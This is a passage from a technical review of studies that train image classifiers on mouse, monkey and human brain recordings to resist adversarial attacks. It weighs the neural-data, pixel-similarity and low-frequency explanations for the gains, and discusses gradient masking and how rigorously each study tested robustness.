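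They started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further to classify the photographs and predict the EEG together. As in the macaque V1 study, the network learned how to weight the two losses. They built 24 versions that differed in the type of EEG branch and in which of the network's four blocks supplied its input. They trained each version on each person's data from three random starting points, 720 networks in total.

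The group attacked the networks with PGD, in both L2 and L-infinity, and with the Carlini and Wagner attack in L2. They defined the gain as the network's accuracy under attack minus that of a ResNet-50 trained only to classify. The table gives the average gains of two versions with simple, fully connected EEG branches.

| Input to the EEG branch | Correlation with recorded EEG | Gain, L2 PGD | Gain, L-infinity PGD | Gain, Carlini and Wagner |
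|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 4 | 0.264 | 1.9 points | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 0.296 | 8.0 points | 4.4 points | 7.6 points |

Guo and colleagues call the gains modest but surprising because the attacks were strong, with L2 budgets of up to 1 for PGD. But the same L2 budget allows less change per pixel in a larger image. If the attacker spreads a budget of 1 evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, each value changes by about 0.0026, or two thirds of a grey level. In a 32 by 32 greyscale image, each value would change by about eight grey levels. Most of the L-infinity budgets in the average were also small, at about a quarter of a grey level or less.

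Networks that predicted the EEG better tended to gain more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 depending on the attack. These figures are probably a little high, because the length of the time window was chosen to maximize the correlation. The design of the EEG branch may also improve both prediction and robustness without one causing the other. When the branch received input from block 3 as well, the gain under L2 PGD roughly quadrupled, while the correlation with the recorded EEG rose by only 0.03. Varying the amount or quality of the EEG data while keeping the design fixed could test whether better prediction itself improves robustness.

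The relationship was strongest for EEG recorded 90 to 140 milliseconds after a picture appeared, around the time when the signal best distinguishes between images. The networks predicted the electrodes at the back of the head best, but robustness was more closely related to how well they predicted the electrodes slightly further forward. Guo and colleagues conclude that later stages of visual processing contribute more to robustness. The evidence for this is weak, since each electrode picks up activity from a wide area. The networks also predicted one of the rearmost electrodes about as well as the noise in the data allows. If nearly all the networks did so, their scores on that electrode would differ too little to correlate strongly with robustness.

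The controls used shuffled EEG and random numbers from two distributions. In the most robust version of the network, the recorded EEG gave the largest gain, but the controls also helped. Controls helped in the mouse study too, but not in the fMRI study. One possible reason they helped here is that the EEG networks were trained on the same 14,886 images 200 times. The networks may have memorised some of the arbitrary pairings, which would have changed the shared layers. Guo and colleagues say that the effect of the signal's general statistics deserves separate study.

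### Comparison with the animal experiments

The fMRI study provides the clearest evidence that later regions give larger gains, because it tested seven regions with one network and the same attacks. The EEG result weakly supports this. In the CORnet-Z experiment with macaque data, IT also did slightly better than V1 and V4. However, that experiment matched each area to a different block and used corruptions instead of attacks, so it does not replicate the fMRI finding.

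The networks in both human studies became more robust even though the recordings did not resolve single neurons. Shao and colleagues (2026) also write that training a network on only coarse properties of how human cortex arranges images is enough to reproduce the pattern of benefits. If so, much of the information that is useful for robustness may survive when a voxel pools the responses of many neurons.

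Whether human recordings work better or worse than animal recordings is still unknown, because the studies differ in nearly everything else.

| Study | Recording | Network | L-infinity attack | Measure of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1, two-photon imaging | ResNet18 | No fixed budget | Smallest change that causes an error |
| Dapello and colleagues | Macaque IT, electrodes | CORnet-S | 0.25 grey levels | Accuracy under attack |
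| Shao and colleagues | Human fMRI, seven regions | ResNet18 | 1 to 7 grey levels | Accuracy relative to clean images, or area under the curve |
| Guo and colleagues | Human EEG | ResNet-50 | Up to about 2.6 grey levels | Difference in accuracy from an unaligned network |

The mouse and fMRI studies both used a ResNet18, but the networks classified 32×32-pixel greyscale images in the mouse study and larger colour photographs in the fMRI study. A direct comparison would require training the same architecture on each kind of recording, with responses to the same images, then attacking the trained networks in the same way.

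The human results are even harder to compare with those of the macaque V1 study, because that study tested corruptions and the two human studies tested deliberate attacks. *Play the (Mis)Match* (Lin, Lee and Kuo, 2026) applied fMRI alignment to a form of distribution shift. This small proof-of-concept study tested whether alignment stops networks from relying on shortcuts, such as identifying a kitchen by the food in it.

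The human studies also do not establish whether alignment makes classifiers more robust on new kinds of object, which it failed to do for CORnet-S. Shao and colleagues chose ImageNet categories that resembled the fMRI photographs, and Guo and colleagues tested new photographs from the same 1,654 categories they had used in training. Shao and colleagues found smaller gains on CIFAR-100, whose categories they did not select to match the recordings, so alignment may help less with unfamiliar objects. They suggest that the low resolution of the CIFAR-100 images is responsible, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

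## What produces the gain: neural data, pixel similarity or a preference for coarse detail?

In several of these experiments, networks trained with intact recordings were more robust than networks trained with shuffled ones. The content of the recordings therefore matters, but the useful part need not be specific to the brain. V1 neurons respond to local patterns of light and dark, so similarities between V1 responses also reflect how visually similar the photographs are.

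Cortical recordings may supply information that other training targets lack, such as which changes to an object leave its identity intact. But any target that rates similar-looking images as similar might work as well, including one computed from the pixels. Training on recordings may also make a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure, which noise and weak attacks disturb less. For mouse V1, the evidence favours pixel similarity and a preference for coarse detail over information specific to cortex. A preference for coarse detail explains the macaque V1 results less well, and it seems to explain only part of the gain from the later human regions.

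### Spatial frequency

Any greyscale image is a sum of waves, striped patterns that each have an orientation, an amplitude and a position. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles it completes over a given distance, often the width of the image. In an image 32 pixels wide, horizontal or vertical waves can have at most 16 cycles per image, at which point neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. Low frequencies carry the layout and broad shading of a scene, and high frequencies carry texture and sharp edges.

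Photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies, whereas independent pixel noise spreads its power evenly over all the waves. Blurring therefore removes much more of the noise than of the picture. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which multiplies the amplitude of a wave with $f$ cycles per pixel by

$$\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels. On a 32-pixel image with $\sigma = 1.5$, a wave of 2 cycles per image keeps 84% of its amplitude, one of 4 cycles keeps 50%, and one of 8 cycles keeps 6%. The same blur multiplies the standard deviation of pixel noise by $1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$, or 0.19. Noise of 20 grey levels, roughly the strongest in the mouse study, shrinks to less than four. A network whose features respond mainly to low frequencies gets a similar benefit without any blurring of its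 input.

An attacker can use a coarse pattern that a blur hardly weakens. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, by several members of the group that ran the mouse study, offers a reason why such attacks should still need larger changes to the image. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so a typical photograph lies further from the boundary between two categories in those directions. On this account, relying more on coarse detail should help a great deal with pixel noise, less with deliberate attacks, and little with corruptions such as fog and reduced contrast, which are themselves coarse. The results with mouse and macaque V1 roughly follow that pattern.

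### A target computed from pixels

In *Pixel-Based Similarities as Alternative to Neural Data in CNN Regularization*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) compared the mouse V1 similarities with similarities between the images themselves. For the image similarities, they treated each image's pixel values as a vector, subtracted the mean and took the cosine for every pair. The two sets of similarities correlated well. They suggest this may not be surprising, since V1 is the first visual area in the cortex.

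There is also a mathematical reason to expect pixel similarity to agree with neurons that prefer coarse patterns. The dot product of two images is the sum of the contributions from all the waves they contain. In photographs, a wave's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. If this holds exactly, and the positions of the waves in the two images are unrelated, then each octave, or doubling of frequency, has four times as many waves as the one before, each with a quarter of the power. The total power per octave stays the same, but contributions from many weak waves tend to cancel. The variance that an octave adds to the dot product is proportional to the number of waves times the square of their power, so it falls to $4 \times (1/4)^2 = 1/4$ with each octave. A 32-pixel image has about four octaves, and the coarsest, from 1 to 2 cycles per image, accounts for about three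 quarters of the variance. Pixel similarity is therefore largely a measure of coarse similarity.

Attias and colleagues then put the pixel similarities into the loss that Li and colleagues had used for the mouse data. This made networks more robust to some attacks. A modified target worked against a wider range:

$$S^{Th}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij} > Th,\\ -1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij} < -Th,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

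For CIFAR10, they set the threshold $Th$ to 0.8 and the weight $\alpha$ to 10. Pairs with pixel similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.3 then get the targets 1, 0 and 0. In practice, they moved the values 1 and −1 very slightly towards zero because the loss applies arctanh, which is infinite at those points.

The modified target pushes the network to spread most images out evenly and to represent nearly matching images almost identically. As in the mouse study, errors on nearly identical pairs add the most to the loss. With a target of 0.999 instead of 1, a network similarity of 0.9 for such a pair would add 54, while a similarity of 0.2 for a pair with a target of 0 would add 0.4. The training set doesn't pair images with their adversarial versions, but such pairs would count as matching. For example, a 32 by 32 image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 has a vector length of 8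 after its mean is subtracted, so an L2 change of 1 can't lower its cosine with the original below 0.99. Spreading images out evenly resembles the effect of the shuffled mouse table, which produced about half of the original gain against attacks.

The group tested the networks with three kinds of random noise and two black-box attacks. One attack used the single-step fast gradient sign method to make adversarial examples on an unregularized network, then transferred them to the tested networks. The other was a decision-based version of the boundary attack, which uses only the network's predicted label. The regularized networks did better in all these tests, averaged over seven training runs, but were slightly less accurate on clean CIFAR10 images. The method also worked with colour images, and with as few as 100 images in the similarity table instead of 5,000.

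Average accuracy also rose on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 common corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. The gains were largest for high-frequency corruptions such as pixel noise, and accuracy did not improve on some corruptions. Successful attacks on the regularized networks contained more low-frequency power than attacks on ordinary ones. Networks trained on the mouse recordings show the same pattern, so the two kinds of target probably change a network in similar ways.

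Attias and colleagues conclude that the pixel target gives the same improvement as neural data. Their results are strong evidence that a network can get most of the benefit of the mouse target without recordings, at least on noise. They are weaker evidence that the two targets are interchangeable, because the group recommends a thresholded pixel target, with the threshold and weight tuned for each combination of datasets. The unmodified pixel similarities, which are closer in form to the mouse table, helped only with some attacks.

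Black-box tests also leave out the attacks that are hardest to resist. A transferred example can fail because the two networks use different features, even if equally small adversarial changes would fool the attacked network. Masked gradients can't affect the decision-based attack, because it uses no gradients. But Attias and colleagues usually ran it for only 50 steps, so it probably stopped well before reaching the smallest successful change. In the original mouse study, the gain was large under noise but less than a quarter of a grey level under white-box attack. Two targets could perform equally in the tests Attias and colleagues ran and still differ by that much under white-box attack.

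### Frequency preference in networks trained on V1

If training with V1 recordings makes a network rely on coarser detail, the change should be visible in its behaviour. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* tests for this in a ResNet18 regularized with the mouse similarities and a VGG-19 co-trained on macaque V1 recordings, comparing each with an ordinary network of the same type.

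For one measurement, the group searched for the smallest adversarial change to each of 1,000 images and split it into its spatial frequencies. A small attack has to concentrate on whatever the network is most sensitive to, so the frequencies in the change indicate which ones the network uses. The half-power frequency is the one below which half of the change's power lies.

The group also made hybrid images, which combine the waves below a mixing frequency from one photograph with the waves above it from a photograph in another category. At a low mixing frequency, nearly all of the hybrid comes from the second photograph, and the network usually assigns it to that photograph's category. As the mixing frequency rises, the network chooses the first photograph's category more often. At the reversal frequency, it chooses the two categories equally often. The reversal frequency is lower for a network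 that can classify images from coarse information.

| Measure | Mouse study: ordinary | Mouse study: regularized | Macaque study: ordinary | Macaque study: co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean smallest adversarial change, L-infinity, in grey levels | 1.34 | 3.09 | 1.93 | 2.64 |
| Half-power frequency, in cycles per pixel | 0.442 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.306 |
| Reversal frequency, as a fraction of the highest frequency along one axis | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.426 | 0.376 |

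Both measures fell substantially with the mouse target. Pixel noise, for comparison, has uniform power over a square of frequencies from −0.5 to 0.5 in each direction, so half its power lies within a circle of area 0.5 and radius $\sqrt{0.5/\pi}$, or 0.40. Attacks on the ordinary ResNet18 were thus finer-grained than pixel noise, and attacks on the regularized one were coarser. In the hybrid test, the reversal frequency fell from about 8 to 6 cycles per image.

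With the macaque target, the reversal frequency fell by only about a third as much, and the half-power frequency hardly changed. Adversarial changes still had to be 37% larger to fool the co-trained network than to fool its baseline, so something other than a frequency shift probably contributed. This comparison had no network trained on shuffled responses, so part of the gain could be a generic effect of co-training.

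The adversarial changes are larger than in the 2019 mouse study, where the medians were below one grey level. One reason is that these attacks had to produce a randomly chosen wrong category, which is harder than causing any error. That alone doesn't explain why the relative gain from the mouse target also grew, from 36% to 131%. The size of the gain evidently depends a good deal on the trained network and the form of the attack.

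The group attributes the difference between the species to the neurons' preferred spatial frequencies and the apparent size of the images. Mouse V1 neurons prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree, and the mice saw images about 67.5 degrees high, which gives 2.7 cycles per image. Macaque V1 neurons prefer about 2.43 cycles per degree, and the monkeys saw images about 6.7 degrees high, which gives 16.3 cycles per image. A training target from mouse V1 therefore reflects mostly coarse structure, while one from macaque V1 keeps much finer detail. When the group examined the main dimensions of the mouse similarity table, they also corresponded to coarse patterns. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preferred frequency, because it includes only one network per species and the networks differed in loss, image set and architecture. Showing monkeys the same photographs at several sizes and training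 a network on each set of responses could test that effect.

Networks that other researchers made robust without brain data show a similar preference for coarse detail. Among 17 CIFAR10 networks, attacks on the robust ones contained more low-frequency power, whether those networks had been made robust to attacks or to corruptions. Networks that withstood larger changes also tended to have lower half-power frequencies. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that the units of robust networks prefer frequencies closer to those of macaque V1 neurons.

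To test whether relying on coarse detail is enough to make a network robust, the group put a fixed Gaussian blur in front of a ResNet18 and trained it on the blurred images. With $\sigma = 1.5$ pixels, it classified about 90% of clean CIFAR10 images correctly and was more robust than ordinary networks to both attacks and corruptions. More blur helped up to a point, after which accuracy on corrupted images fell. On ImageNet, the accuracy of other robust networks followed the curve for blurred networks less closely than on CIFAR10, and the group suggests that some robust features of larger images aren't low-frequency.

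*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports less benefit from constraining a network to low frequencies, which gave no robustness to L-infinity PGD on CIFAR10 but 41% robustness on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Part of the conflict over CIFAR10 may come from how the two groups measured robustness. For example, if a blur raised the smallest successful change from one grey level to three, the mean distance would triple, but accuracy under an attack of eight grey levels would stay near zero. The difference between the two datasets also suggests that the benefit depends on which frequencies distinguish the categories. The coarse shape of a digit usually identifies it, but telling a cat from a dog may take finer detail. The paper also finds that a network can be robust without relying on low frequencies.

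### Steering networks towards chosen frequencies

A correlation between robustness and a preference for coarse detail doesn't show which causes which. A network that learns robust features for another reason may end up using lower spatial frequencies because such features tend to be coarse. In May 2026, Shao and colleagues tested this by training networks to favour particular frequencies without brain data and comparing these networks with their fMRI-guided ones.

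They considered both the low frequencies that the mouse work had pointed to and a one-octave band, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which they call the human channel. Earlier research had found that noise in this band severely impairs human object recognition, while noise at other frequencies has little effect. Networks that relied mostly on this band had also been more robust to attack. A mild blur leaves part of the band intact, so the human channel might have produced gains that others had credited to low frequencies.

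The group first measured which frequencies the guided networks relied on. They attacked each network with PGD at a budget of four grey levels, kept the successful attacks, and calculated the share of their power in each frequency band. They then correlated the change in each share, relative to the unguided baseline, with the gain in robustness across seven guided networks and three controls.

| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with the robustness gain |
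|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Networks guided by later regions relied more on both candidate ranges and less on the finest detail. The correlation was negative between 7 and 14 cycles, so coarser isn't always better. The profiles were similar across budgets and attacks. But the shifts in frequency were small, and a rank correlation doesn't measure their size because it depends only on the order of the networks.

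To impose a preference directly, the group trained new ResNet18 networks on the same 50 ImageNet categories and replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with altered copies. The alteration, called phase scrambling, keeps the amplitude of every wave but moves the waves outside a chosen band to random positions. If a wave has phase $\phi$ and the computer draws a random phase $\phi_r$, the new phase is the angle of

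$$M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)e^{i\phi_r},$$

where $M$ is 1 inside the protected band, 0 far outside it and in between near its edges. With an original phase of 0° and a random phase of 90°, a wave keeps its phase when $M = 1$, moves to 45° when $M = 0.5$, and moves to 90° when $M = 0$. The scrambled frequencies still contribute contrast but no longer form recognisable shapes, so the network has a reason to ignore them. Simply filtering those frequencies out gives it less reason to do so, because it can go back to using them in the unaltered images. When the group tried filtering, the frequency preferences shifted less cleanly and robustness didn't improve.

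One set of altered images protected the human channel, and another protected only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. Two more sets protected the frequencies that Gaussian blurs let through, one using a single blur width of 1.5 pixels and the other a mixture of widths. The group trained five networks for each condition and attacked them with PGD, using maximum perturbations from one to seven grey levels.

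Networks steered towards the human channel became less robust than the baseline, and a stronger bias made them even less robust. Networks steered towards low frequencies were about as robust as the baseline or slightly more so. When the group protected the human channel in some images and the lowest frequencies in others, the networks relied more on both ranges, as the guided networks do, but were still less robust than the baseline. Scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness, though less than scrambling only the lowest frequencies did. In these experiments, the human channel did not produce robustness and did not seem especially necessary for it.

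It is not entirely clear which frequencies the human-channel condition protected. The methods section puts the centre of the mask at 4.5 octaves. Counted from 1 cycle per image, that is $2^{4.5}$, or about 23 cycles. At the stated width, the mask would then mainly protect 16 to 32 cycles, below most of the intended band. But the group reports that reliance rose in the targeted range, so the centre may be a misprint or be counted from another reference point.

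The 1.5-pixel condition is also milder than it seems. Shao and colleagues took that width from the blurred CIFAR10 network, whose images were 32 pixels wide, and applied it to images 224 pixels wide. The blur halves the amplitude of waves at 4 cycles per image in the smaller images but at 28 in the larger ones, so it keeps a good deal of fairly fine detail. The other two low-frequency conditions are better tests of coarse structure.

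The most informative comparison is between steered and guided networks that the group trained in nearly the same way from the same kind of pretrained network. Steering towards the lowest frequencies produced about twice the frequency shift seen in the guided networks, but the steered network was no more robust than any of them. The mixture of blurs produced up to four times the shift and matched the robustness of the network guided by LO, the region that processes whole shapes. The LO-guided network had hardly shifted towards low frequencies. If the shift were the main cause of the guided networks' robustness, the steered networks should have gained at least as much as the best guided network.

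Shao and colleagues conclude that a preference for coarse detail is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. They also compared the networks' distances between 1,000 photographs with those in V1, V4 and TO. Most steered networks were no closer to the brain than the baseline was, but the guided ones clearly were. The group suggests that guidance works by placing images of the same category closer together and making them easier to separate from others, a change that an earlier analysis had found in the guided networks. Training on only coarse properties of the human arrangement had also reproduced the pattern of robustness gains, though the group leaves open which specific changes in the arrangement matter.

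The case against low frequencies as the main cause is good but incomplete. The steered networks spent much of their training on scrambled images, which may have reduced their accuracy more than a gentler method would, and the robustness measure counts that loss. The result for the mixture of blurs is also more impressive than the group's word "modest" suggests. In the earlier ranking, LO gave more robustness than V1, V2 or V4, so a network with no brain data apparently did better than networks guided by those three regions. The low-frequency explanation can't easily account for the further gain from TO, or for how LO gave so much robustness with so little shift.

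Shao and colleagues acknowledge that building a frequency preference into the architecture, as the fixed blur does, might work better than training one in. They caution that a blur layer also changes the gradients that a white-box attacker uses. Because a blur is linear, these gradients are still exact, but they are weak at high frequencies, which could make an attack harder to find.

### Which explanation fits which recordings

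For mouse V1, coarse pixel similarity explains most of what researchers have observed. The neurons prefer coarse patterns, the similarity table correlates with pixel similarity, and the regularized network shifted strongly towards low frequencies. A target made without neural data gave comparable gains in black-box tests. The mouse table could still contain extra information that helps only against white-box attacks, but no experiment has shown this.

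The source of the gain is less clear for macaque V1. The frequency shift was small, and when Safarani and colleagues changed only the amplitudes of a noisy photograph's waves in the earlier test, they did not reproduce what the co-trained network emphasised. Features other than coarse detail probably contribute, but they may not be specific to cortex. Simple artificial edge filters would share many of V1's properties, and nobody has co-trained the same network on their responses.

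The best evidence that neural data adds information beyond what pixels supply comes from the later visual areas. If the gain came from a general preference for coarse detail, it should extend to pictures of any object, but the network aligned with macaque IT gained nothing on unfamiliar categories. In the human data, the later regions gave larger gains than would be expected from steering the network towards low frequencies. The useful information might still come from object categories rather than from the brain as such. The question is open for EEG because Guo and colleagues tested neither frequency preferences nor a pixel target.

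A direct test would be to train one architecture with one loss on the same photographs and change only the target. The targets would include pixel similarities, V1, IT, a shuffled version of each, and similarities based on people's judgements. The weight of the extra loss would be tuned separately for each target so that all the networks had the same accuracy on clean images. Each network would then be attacked using AutoAttack with the same perturbation budgets. If pixel similarities improved robustness as much as IT did, any smooth target would probably work. If IT improved it more, the networks should also be tested on image categories that were not in the recordings.

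One could also remove the pixel information from a neural target. The experimenter would fit a straight line that predicts the neural similarities from the pixel similarities and train on what remains,

$$R_{ij} = S^{\text{neural}}_{ij} - \left(a + b\,S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij}\right).$$

If neural and pixel similarities correlated at 0.8, removing the part of neural similarity that pixel similarity predicts linearly would leave 36% of its variance. If training on this remainder improved robustness more than training on a shuffled version of it, the extra gain would have to come from something that pixel similarity doesn't capture linearly. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the remainder also contains most of the recording noise and the errors of the predictive model.

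To test the role of coarse detail, researchers could instead change the attack, removing all spatial frequencies above a chosen cutoff from the perturbation after each PGD step so that only coarse changes remain. A network that is robust because it ignores fine detail would then lose most of its advantage over an ordinary network, whereas one that had learned better representations of objects should keep it.

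## Do the gains survive strong attacks?

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Some of the gains from cortical data have survived strong attacks. Li and colleagues tuned several attacks for each of their mouse-trained networks, and Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their fMRI-guided networks. But the gain in the mouse study is much smaller than the gain from adversarial training. VOneNet, which starts with a hand-built model of V1, gained far more than the mouse-trained networks against small perturbations, though most of that gain depended on random noise in the model.

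### How a fragile network can pass the test

Gradient masking leaves PGD with missing or misleading gradients, even though adversarial examples exist close to the original image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways a defence can cause it. The defence may contain an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding every pixel to one of a few values. It may alter the network or the image at random, so the gradient differs each time. Or it may pass the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient explodes or shrinks to nothing.

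Such defences were once common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at that year's ICLR machine-learning conference as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking, and the researchers developed techniques to get around each kind of masking.

Gradients can also vanish in a network with no special defence, if the scores it gives to the categories are large. Take two categories with scores $z_y$ for the correct one and $z_o$ for the other, and let $p_y$ be the probability that the network assigns to the correct one. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

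$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\left(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_o\right).$$

If the correct category leads by 2, $p_y$ is 0.88 and the factor in front is 0.12. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions but shrinks the factor to about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD then leaves the image at its random starting point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and just dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate measure of its robustness.

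An attack's strength also depends on its settings. Ten steps of a tenth of a grey level can move a pixel by only one grey level, even if the budget allows eight. Steps that are too large overshoot. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

If the network contains random noise $z$, a single gradient reflects one draw of the noise. The attacker should average over several:

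$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x L\left(f(x,z_t),y\right).$$

Averaging the gradient over $T$ random draws, a method called expectation over transformation, reduces its random error by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, so 25 draws cut the error to a fifth. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that adds noise of learned strength to a network's weights during adversarial training. They used 100 ImageNet categories and a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by at most four grey levels. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 50.9% of images correctly without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

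### An early warning from saturated networks

Masking had already affected brain-inspired defences before anyone trained a classifier on cortical recordings for robustness. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) drew on the structure of the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Parts of these branches behave like switches, so a neuron can simply add together only about ten to a few hundred inputs. Artificial units often add many more, and an attacker can shift the total by changing each input slightly. If a unit gives each of 784 pixels a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction moves the sum by about 0.78.

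Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a penalty that pushes the networks' units into saturation, the flat part of their response curve, where a small change in input barely affects the output. They then attacked the networks with the one-step fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by up to 64 grey levels. Their saturated convolutional network classified 98.5% of the attacked digits correctly, compared with 83.8% for an adversarially trained network and 5.6% for an ordinary one. They also reported unprecedented robustness to iterative attacks.

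Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge trained three-layer networks with the same penalty and examined their gradients (*Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, 2017). One of the networks used sigmoid units, which turn an input $h$ into $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$, with slope $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$. At $h=20$ the output is so close to 1 that single precision rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed slope is zero. For 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack had not changed the image.

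To fix this, they computed the gradient on a copy of the network with a lower gain, which scaled down the input to each sigmoid. Cutting $h$ from 20 to 5 leaves the output at 0.993 but restores a slope of about 0.007. When they tested the original network on the resulting adversarial images, its accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 1.7%, slightly below the 2.5% of an ordinary network. In a second network, which used rectified linear units, the problem was in the final scores, and scaling these down reduced accuracy under attack from 98.0% to 8.4%.

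Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. Their comment still applies to neural regularization, which also adds a term to the training loss. The saturated networks contained no randomness and no non-differentiable operations, so the extra loss term was enough to mask their gradients.

### AutoAttack and its limits

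Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to choose attack settings, which they had often chosen badly. It combines four attacks, and an image counts toward a network's robust accuracy only if all four fail.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget to explore widely, and check their progress at fixed points. With 100 steps and a budget of eight grey levels, each attack starts with steps of 16 grey levels and first checks its progress after 22 steps. If fewer than three quarters of those steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has stopped improving.

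One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 4 and 1 and the first category is correct, the loss is −1/4, and it is still −1/4 if they are 500, 400 and 100. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong categories in turn. Averaged over 43 models, the self-adjusting attack left an accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with the DLR loss. The best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.8% with cross-entropy, so changing the loss mattered more than changing the step size.

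Of the other two attacks, FAB is white-box and looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Square Attack is black-box and makes up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients cannot affect it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. All but two were less accurate under it than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, but it can't replace an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs for one defence after studying how that defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose creators had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

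Evaluators also look for signs of masking. Athalye and colleagues listed five:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, although more steps should help.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although it has less information.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
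- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Any of these five signs is a reason for suspicion, but their absence is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. The noise defence that Popovic and colleagues broke had shown none of them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) give a longer checklist and warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

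### How the cortical-data studies attacked their networks

The studies in the table all used white-box attacks.

| Study | Attacks and steps | Norm and budget |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, mouse V1 | PGD, 10 to 200 steps; gradient-based boundary attack | L-infinity and L2; smallest successful change |
| Pirlot and colleagues, macaque V1 | Fast gradient sign method, one step | L-infinity; scale unclear |
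| Dapello and colleagues, macaque IT | PGD | L-infinity; 0.25 grey levels |
| Djambazovska, macaque IT | PGD | Values around 0.2; scale unclear |
| Shao and colleagues, human fMRI | PGD, AutoAttack and three others | L-infinity; 1 to 7 grey levels for PGD |
| Guo and colleagues, human EEG | PGD; Carlini and Wagner attack | L-infinity, up to about 2.6 grey levels; L2, up to 1 for PGD |

Safarani and colleagues tested only corruptions, though researchers later attacked one of their networks in the work on spatial frequency. Attias and colleagues relied on black-box attacks for their pixel target.

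The table lists AutoAttack only for the fMRI study. The brain regions ranked in the same order under AutoAttack as under PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to have produced that order. The EEG study has some protection against masking because it used the Carlini and Wagner attack, which relies on differences between class scores and still works when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. In the most robust of the simple EEG networks, the gain under this attack was nearly as large as under L2 PGD.

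An apparently very large attack barely affected the network that Djambazovska trained only on IT responses. This is one of the warning signs, so the result needs to be checked with AutoAttack or a much larger budget.

Li and colleagues were unusually careful for 2019, before AutoAttack existed. Their group included Brendel and Bethge, who had written the comment on saturated networks. They ran PGD with step sizes from $10^{-6}$ to 1, increasing by factors of ten. A step of $10^{-4}$ is 0.03 grey levels, small enough to measure the difference of about a quarter of a grey level between their networks. The mouse target also kept its lead over the other targets throughout the search, as the attacks found smaller changes, whereas a lead that came from slowing the attack down should have shrunk.

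The L2 result is also reassuring because the attack follows the decision boundary using the gap between the two highest scores. Large scores can't make the gradient of that gap vanish the way they do with cross-entropy. The main L-infinity result relied on PGD with cross-entropy, but the gain remained under an L-infinity attack in the supplement that also follows the boundary.

The group's own argument against masking, based on the L0 attacks, is weaker. Even if those attacks worked equally well on all the networks, that wouldn't rule out a problem specific to cross-entropy. SparseFool, one of the L0 attacks, estimates where the decision boundary lies, so it could succeed on a network whose cross-entropy gradients had vanished.

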